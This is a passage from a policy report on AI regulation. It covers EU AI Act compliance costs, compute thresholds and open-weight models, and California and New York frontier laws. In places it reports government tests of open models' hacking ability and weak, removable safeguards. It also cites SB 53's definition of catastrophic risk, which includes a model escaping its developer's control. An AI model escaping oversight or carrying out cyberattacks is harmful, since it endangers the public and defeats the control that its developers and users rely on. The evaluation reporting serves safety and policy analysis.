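However, some of the study's choices make its estimate too low. It leaves out external legal advice and the income a company loses while waiting for certification. It also assumes that reviewers charge €400 an hour, while the certification company BSI (2025) lists €545 an hour for some of its work under the Act. At that rate, the longest product review would cost about €10,200 instead of €7,500. This would hardly change the total, but delay could affect it much more.

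### The dispute over the total cost

Benjamin Mueller gave a much larger figure in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. Mueller also claimed that a small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

Renda's employer, the Brussels think tank CEPS, published corrections in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The study had estimated that a company starting from scratch would spend €29,277 to meet the main requirements for an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17%. Mueller appeared to have applied this percentage to all investment in AI, but the study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that many companies already did some of the required work. Accounting for the 10% share alone would reduce €31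 billion to about €3 billion.

CEPS thought that Mueller had reached €400,000 by adding the highest set-up cost to a year of maintenance. That is a reasonable figure for the first year of a company with 100 employees that has no quality system and uses outside auditors. It is too high for a company with 50 employees, for which the study gives at most €319,000, and it doesn't apply to a company that only uses someone else's high-risk system.

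Mueller told Tech Monitor that sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy. A Commission official replied that most AI in those sectors would not be high-risk. In education, for example, the rules cover software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not every program a school uses. The share was still a guess, because nobody could yet count the systems the law would cover.

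Mueller's argument about incumbents was better. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reported that the Commission's official impact assessment left out the cost of quality systems. Commission staff thought including it would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such systems. Mueller answered that if established companies already had them, the cost would fall mainly on new ones. Renda and colleagues also expected small companies to be less likely to have them. The Commission's assumption is plausible for makers of medical devices, which have long faced safety rules, but less so for a startup that makes hiring software.

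Later estimates vary even more. A paper by Intellera (2022) looked at small and medium-sized companies. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, one method gave a cost of €301,200, and another, based on the value of the AI market, gave about €4 million. Help from EU-funded support and testing centres reduced the lower figure to €229,444. These are all forecasts, and they vary too much to be a good guide to what a real company will pay.

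People still use the larger numbers despite the corrections. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, wrote *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argued for relief for makers of machines and medical devices. The headline gave the same total as Mueller's press release from almost five years earlier.

### What model developers might pay

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. It assumed that developers would need five additional employees for at least three months, as well as outside tests, documentation and a quality system. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the estimated cost was about €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For one trained with 10^26, it was €1.4 million, or 0.07%.

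The Future Society called these costs negligible, but its percentages are based on development budgets that few startups would have. It assumed that each developer bought its own chips and had annual labour costs of €41 million, based on half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022.

The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €980,000 for a model trained with 10^25 operations, or 0.42% of a €234 million investment. At Heim and Koessler's price, renting that much computing would cost about $7 million. If a developer that rented it spent €20 million in total, compliance would take almost 5% of its budget. That would be a real burden, but it probably wouldn't keep out a company that could otherwise build the model. For models below 10^25 operations, the final Act requires much less than the Parliament's draft did, so the €820,000 estimate is too high for most small developers.

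### Relief for small companies and the 2026 Omnibus

Small companies can face much lower maximum fines. For many violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the lower of the two amounts as the maximum for companies with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. A small company with €10 million in turnover would face a maximum of €300,000. But fines for developers of general-purpose models come under a separate article, whose 2024 text had no lower maximum for small companies.

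The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. A startup can use one to find out whether its product is high-risk, which it might otherwise have to pay a lawyer to determine. The European Commission later proposed adding an EU-wide sandbox from 2028. Small companies may also submit simpler technical documentation.

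*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act in July 2026. The European Commission had proposed the changes because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. Without the changes, companies might have spent money on compliance before knowing what the standards required.

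The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not withdraw the duties already in force for general-purpose models. It also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and a ban on child sexual abuse material, both of which apply from 2 December 2026.

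The trade group ACT had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026), it thought the Omnibus addressed several of its members' concerns but left some gaps. The delay also helps large companies that make high-risk systems, and the public has to wait longer for the protections.

Other changes favour companies below a certain size. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), the relief for small companies now extends to "small mid-caps", which can have up to 750 employees and either up to €150 million in revenue or up to €129 million in assets. These companies can also face lower maximum fines for many violations. The European Commission plans guidelines on simpler ways for small companies and small mid-caps to meet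 parts of the quality-system requirement, which could considerably reduce the cost behind the €330,000 estimate.

Extending the relief helps companies that had outgrown the old limit, but a threshold remains. A small mid-cap with €150 million in revenue faces a maximum fine of €4.5 million for many violations. If it grew slightly and lost its status, the maximum would rise to €15 million. A company that obeys the law pays no fine, so the higher maximum gives it less reason to stay small than the French labour laws gave firms with 49 employees. Losing the simpler quality-system rules might matter more, because that would raise costs even for companies that comply.

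### Who signed the Code of Practice

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of these models, and the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

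Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026.

A developer that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the law. Signatories have a recognised way to show that they comply, while other companies have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Doing so could cost a small developer more than it costs Meta, which has a large legal staff. But following a published code may be cheaper for a small company than working out its own interpretation of the Act.

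One rule in the safety chapter might favour established developers. Signatories must have independent experts test models with systemic risk, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Showing this takes detailed information about the earlier model, which a developer will usually have only for its own models or perhaps for open-weight ones. Google could compare a new model with its predecessor, but a newcomer would have to find a suitable open-weight model or pay for outside testing. The code also exempts signatories that cannot find a qualified tester.

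The list of signatories gives some support to the coverage-gap claim, but the Act covers more companies than the code does. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act applies to developers outside the EU if they place their systems or models on the EU market. A Chinese company that does so has the same duties as an American or French one. Enforcing those duties could be difficult if the company has no staff or assets in Europe and people can already download its model.

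### Enforcement and the evidence on competition

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined any model developer under the Act so far. Developers may be complying, or the Commission may just have had little time to investigate.

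There is no good evidence yet that the Act has caused AI companies to leave the European market or stay out of it. The high-risk duties, which could burden small companies most, have not started to apply, though some companies may have changed their plans in advance. Before the Act became law, several people told Renda and colleagues in interviews that they might avoid making regulated systems to escape the cost, but this does not show that any company left the market.

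There is also no clear case of a company withholding a product because of the Act. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing Llama models from the EU, and Apple delayed some AI features there. Meta's main concern was reportedly the use of Europeans' personal data for training, which the GDPR governs, while Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. These decisions show that European regulation can affect which AI products people get, but they are weak evidence about the AI Act's effects.

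Researchers could get better evidence after December 2027 by comparing the number of new companies making hiring software, which the high-risk rules cover, with the number making business software they do not cover. They could also check whether customers drop small AI suppliers, as websites dropped small vendors after the GDPR. Until then, claims about the Act's effect on competition rest mostly on forecasts of compliance costs.

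## Open-weight models and the limits of thresholds, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, describes it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in December 2024. V3's training used too little compute to reach the main thresholds in European or American rules.

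### DeepSeek-V3 and the thresholds

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of them at a time. For each token it activates about 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Only the active parameters count in the formula for training compute, so the estimate is

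6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European Union's threshold and about 3% of the 10^26-operation threshold in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, the figure would have been about 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold.

DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, for 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a year would have cost about $36 million. This is probably closer to what a competitor would need to spend, but it is still well below the $100 million threshold in SB 1047.

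DeepSeek claims in its report that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and better than any other open-weight model. Meta had used more than 11 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3. Independent figures from Epoch AI broadly support DeepSeek's claim about performance. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). V3 scored 133, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129. The table shows Epoch's scores and compute estimates for several models, though Epoch calls the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

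| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
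| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same with roughly 1% of the compute. It scored 22 points more than GPT-4 with less than a third of the compute. All four open-weight models in the table, including OpenAI's, used less than 10^25 FLOP of compute.

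A lower threshold would cover them, but also many other developers. A training run of 3 × 10^24 operations costs about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's price, or about $5 million based on DeepSeek's own figures. Many startups can raise that much, so the rules would begin to apply to the companies that the entrenchment claim is about.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, is larger. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's paper on the model, reports 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. By the formula, a model of this size passes the European threshold of 10^25 after training on about 16 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for that earlier model. Nvidia's page on K3 lists the amount of training text as undisclosed, but K3 is probably above the threshold if Moonshot used at least slightly more text than for K2. Reaching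 10^26 would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as K2, which seems much less likely.

### What training compute leaves out

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better methods make a given amount of compute about 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations after one year, 1.3 × 10^25 after two and 4.6 × 10^24 after three. The last figure is less than half the European threshold. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which it released a year earlier.

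The cost falls even faster because chips also improve. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a capability that first took a $70 million training run would cost about $18 million after one year and less than $5 million after two.

Gundlach and colleagues also argue that spending more on compute brings smaller and smaller gains. Their model uses a formula for loss, a measure of a language model's errors in predicting text:

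L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the training compute. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a model with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. With these figures, the difference in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

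This would make compute thresholds less useful, because models below the line would become almost as capable as those above it. But the timing depends heavily on the formula, and with an older one the difference peaks only after about ten years. A small difference in loss might also matter a great deal in a contest, such as between an attacker and a defender. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the model holds for newer methods in which an AI system learns from its own attempts at a task, because the system could then learn skills that are rare or absent in human text.

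Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, exposes another weakness of thresholds. DeepSeek used outputs from a model in the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. The whole stage of training that included this distillation took about 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. Training the stronger model may have taken far more, but the formula counts only the operations used to train V3.

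Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model benefits from all the compute the original developer used, and typically adds about 1% more. The original developer may have tested the model carefully without knowing what someone else would later train it to do.

Users can make a model more capable by devoting more computation to each answer and by giving it software tools and a memory. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model has enough computation when it is used. Ansari offers this as an illustration and doesn't test it, but such a model would be at a tenth of the European threshold.

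Officials also have trouble checking the training compute figures that developers give them. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but only the developer knows how much text it was trained on.

Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine first, much as Heim and Koessler do. Raising the European threshold to 10^26, as some researchers have proposed, would exempt some smaller developers, but it would also exempt GPT-5, by Epoch's estimate.

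### How far open-weight models trail

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how soon open-weight models match earlier closed ones. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better.

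Epoch's test for "significantly better" is generous to open models. Its researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Leading companies sometimes don't release their best models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although running open models on outside services may have made them look worse in private tests.

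In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, on an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90%. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

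Hacking tests are more useful than general scores for assessing the coverage-gap claim. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner problems to ones that require deep expertise, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 there, which was almost seven months older.

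AISI's testers did little to draw out the open models' full abilities, so they may have slightly underestimated these models. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-protected company. AISI also warns against applying its results to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

The comparison models predate a large jump in hacking ability that AISI observed in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open-weight models would soon follow. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it had not caught up. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack,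 while the leading models did so on about 20.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results. A model that learns from another model's answers might become good at common tasks without gaining the skills needed for the hardest ones. If so, a strong general score could make an open model look more dangerous than it is.

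In October 2026 Epoch put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has grown. But even a model half a year behind can be dangerous. Epoch also reported that month that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

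That is the kind of evidence that would support the claim of a coverage gap. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its old name, Zhipu.ai, promising to withhold models whose risks it could not reduce. Its earlier models used less than 5 × 10^24 operations, far below the American thresholds. If GLM-5.3 is also below them, only voluntary promises and whatever European or Chinese rules apply restrict the release of such a model.

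### After the weights are public

As AISI explains, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor requests, ban users or fix safeguards that fail. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards.

The safeguards in recent open-weight models were weak to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

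Oversight of open-weight models therefore has to happen mostly before release. A regulator could fine a developer afterwards, but the fine would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Duties that suit closed models, such as reporting incidents, are also less useful for open-weight models, because the developer may not know who is using a copy or for what.

The release of K3 shows that institutes can test a foreign developer's model before its weights are published. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their findings on 23 July. They had no power to delay publication, and a week may be too little time to test for every serious danger. But other developers could also offer a model through their own service first, and wait longer before publishing the weights.

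A government could also regulate the companies that host a model. K3 is too large for ordinary computers. Nvidia's page lists its weights in a four-bit format, about half a byte per parameter, so the weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes and would need about 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most businesses that use K3 will probably rent it from a cloud company, which could verify its customers' identities and watch for misuse.

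Ansari examined 20 ways to oversee models while people use them, and found that the technology for 15 was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a government determined to avoid them, and people who run a model on their own hardware also avoid many of them. Hardware requirements also give only temporary protection. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

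Open weights also have benefits that a ban would remove. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to another company, and a startup can adapt one without worrying that the developer will withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

### Why laws still concentrate on the frontier

In AISI's tests since 2023, the most capable models have always been closed, so a law for frontier companies should still cover new dangers where they first appear.

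The lag between closed and open models gives people time to prepare. If tests show that a closed model can find a serious weakness in common software, its developer can warn the software's makers months before an open model can find it. This works only if someone tests the closed model and shares the results, which is an argument for strict rules at the frontier even if nobody can enforce them elsewhere.

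Developers can fix many software flaws in four to seven months, but that may not be enough time for every hospital and town council to install the fixes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. It also reports the opposing view of Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more.

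The serious incidents involving AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026 also came from large companies.

The evidence therefore supports the coverage-gap claim, but doesn't show that legislators chose the wrong companies. A frontier law can be worth having even if it has a gap. The White House's exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on these grounds, because it would apply even to those at the frontier.

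### The companies behind the leading open models

The companies behind these models are large enough to afford safety tests and a legal department. Moonshot has backing from Alibaba and Tencent and was seeking about $2 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $30 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 Raises Stakes in China's Open-Weight AI Race*. Z.ai's shares were worth about $65 billion in July 2026.

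A revenue threshold might still exempt Moonshot and Z.ai. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that Moonshot had passed that figure by early March. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, and CAISI notes that it had doubled every year since 2022. At that pace, Z.ai's revenue would not pass SB 53's $500 million threshold until 2028. Z.ai's market value is already more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, so a test based on research spending or money raised would more accurately measure what it can afford.

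A rule could cover Moonshot and Z.ai and still exempt almost every small developer, although an American or European regulator would have few ways to enforce it in China.

### Revenue, usage and price

If safety rules protected incumbents, one might expect open-weight competitors to struggle, and their revenue is indeed tiny. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion. The figures for Moonshot and Z.ai add up to about $205 million, or 0.3% of that. The figures come from different dates, but even if Moonshot and Z.ai had since tripled their revenue, their total would be less than 1% of Anthropic's. The comparison leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba.

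Revenue greatly understates how much people use open models. A business that downloads a model may pay its developer nothing, and open models are usually cheaper to rent. AISI calculated that, at each developer's advertised prices, a 100-million-token run in its simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If customers spent $99 on Opus and $1 on V4-Pro at those prices, V4-Pro would have 1% of the revenue but about 42% of the tokens.

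Nobody has to report running a downloaded model, so its total usage is hard to measure. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in global use of Chinese models, although American models were still more widely adopted. It also found that DeepSeek lagged on cost. That seems to conflict with AISI's later figures, but a cheap model can become expensive if it needs many attempts to finish a job.

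On tasks that both models completed every time, AISI still found large savings. Tasks cost an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a separate comparison, they cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. These were hacking tasks, so savings on ordinary office work could differ.

Competition from open-weight models became more serious in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues say that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that businesses were increasingly questioning what they paid for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

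### How much concentration could regulation explain?

Safety regulation can explain very little of the concentration so far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already among the leaders in 2023, when the main American measures were voluntary. Executive Order 14110 required reports for less than 15 months, SB 1047 never became law, and the Commission could not fine model developers under the AI Act until August 2026. None of these measures could have kept many challengers out of the market before Anthropic and OpenAI grew large.

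The revenue gap is also too large for compliance costs to explain. The hypothetical $2 million compliance cost would be a heavier burden for Moonshot, at 2% of its early 2026 revenue compared with 0.003% of Anthropic's, but Anthropic earns hundreds of times as much. Chinese developers have avoided most of the costs of American safety measures and still have far less revenue. This comparison is only suggestive, because they also have other disadvantages, including weaker models and customers' worries about security.

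The cost and supply of computing are a better explanation. Serving millions of customers can still be expensive when training the model was cheap, as it was for V3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies provide that capacity, but they may keep much of the revenue.

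The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The restrictions may have done more to protect American AI companies from competition than any safety law, but their purpose is national security and they apply whether or not a model is safe. Their effect is hard to judge, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad and a shortage may have given DeepSeek a reason to find more efficient methods.

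Restrictions on open-weight models could affect competition much more than the safety rules governments have adopted so far, because they would remove the cheapest alternative to the incumbents' products and raise costs for startups that build on it. A person quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) argued that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. These executives could also be worried about misuse, and tests by AISI and CAISI give them reason to be. But their companies would benefit from the restrictions either way, so proposals to limit open weights need stronger evidence of danger than rules whose costs fall mainly on incumbents.

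## State laws written for large developers, 2025 to 2026

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators who still wanted rules for frontier models needed a better way to choose which developers to regulate. A fixed threshold based only on training compute could miss a capable model trained with little compute, and it would reach smaller companies as chips improved. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold but reserves most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws.

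### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in detail for entity-based thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a few months before SB 53 became law. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper, and Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office.

The paper first discusses how hard it is to measure models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation on each question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, even though it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding.

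Training compute is also getting harder to define. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate some of its training text with an older model. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over the American threshold, but the model is exempt if the law counts only the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such questions, including whether to count computing that a developer repeats after a training run fails. They worry that states would answer them differently, so a model could be regulated in one state and exempt in another.

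Legislators could try to avoid this by regulating any model with dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

Some risks also have little to do with any single model. A thief might steal a training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each falls below a law's compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. For this reason, American law often regulates financial companies as institutions, while it approves medicines individually.

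Their sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. Legislators can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and would seldom need to change the threshold. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but American courts already have ways of treating related companies as one.

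A $1 billion threshold would spare startups, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an advantage. They admit that it would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer for that case. They suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and doubt that restricting who may possess powerful models would work without international cooperation. Their admission that the threshold could be inadequate became more important in 2026, when AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

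California set its threshold by revenue instead of research spending, and the two tests can give opposite results. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could spend more than $1 billion a year on research and still be far below California's threshold. A software company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $200 million on one large model would be above California's threshold but exempt under the sample statute. Revenue is easy to verify, though, and a revenue test protects companies that don't have customers yet.

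### What SB 53 requires

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue of companies under common control counts towards the total, so a frontier developer with no revenue still qualifies as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds the threshold.

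| Subject | Every frontier developer | Only those above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses | Also publish summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Same |
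| Use inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Don't mislead people about catastrophic risk | Also don't mislead people about compliance with the framework |
| Employees who report dangers | Don't retaliate against them, and tell them their rights | Also provide an anonymous way to report inside the company |
| Civil penalty | None under this law | Up to $1 million for each violation |

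Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

A smaller frontier developer has light duties. It could meet the publication requirement with one web page, and it doesn't need a safety framework. If it failed to report an incident, it would break the law but not face the $1 million penalty, which applies only to large developers. Its employees could still sue if it punished them for reporting a danger.

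A startup that adapts another company's model probably isn't a frontier developer. The law adds the compute from the original training to the compute from fine-tuning, but whether a company is a frontier developer also depends on how much compute it used itself. A startup that used 10^23 operations to fine-tune another company's 10^26-operation model would have used only a thousandth of the threshold.

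SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. Its definition of releasing a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so a company that publishes the weights of a model above the 10^26-operation compute threshold has the same duties as one that keeps them private. But many open-weight models fall below that threshold. Kimi K3, for example, is probably well below it, so SB 53 would not cover Moonshot on the basis of that model, regardless of the company's revenue.

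The law is therefore only partly entity-based. A rich company that has never used 10^26 operations on a model has no duties under it, and a covered company's framework has to cover only its frontier models. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less than 10^26 operations. OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report for it only if the true figure was above that threshold, though the company might publish one anyway.

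In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. Each year from 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but it can't change them itself. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds without a new law.

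SB 53 became milder before it passed. A mid-2025 version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not require them. According to a later California Legislature analysis, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and let companies withhold their assessments of internal risks from the public.

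These changes could be signs of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, but the list doesn't show who asked for them or why. They mainly benefit large developers, because smaller ones would not have paid the larger penalty anyway.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used SB 1047's approach. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that its duties were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

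The change in the test helped developers that had plenty of investment but little revenue. A startup that spent $150 million on training could have had the same duties as Google under the original test, but under the final one it has only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The final law also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState.

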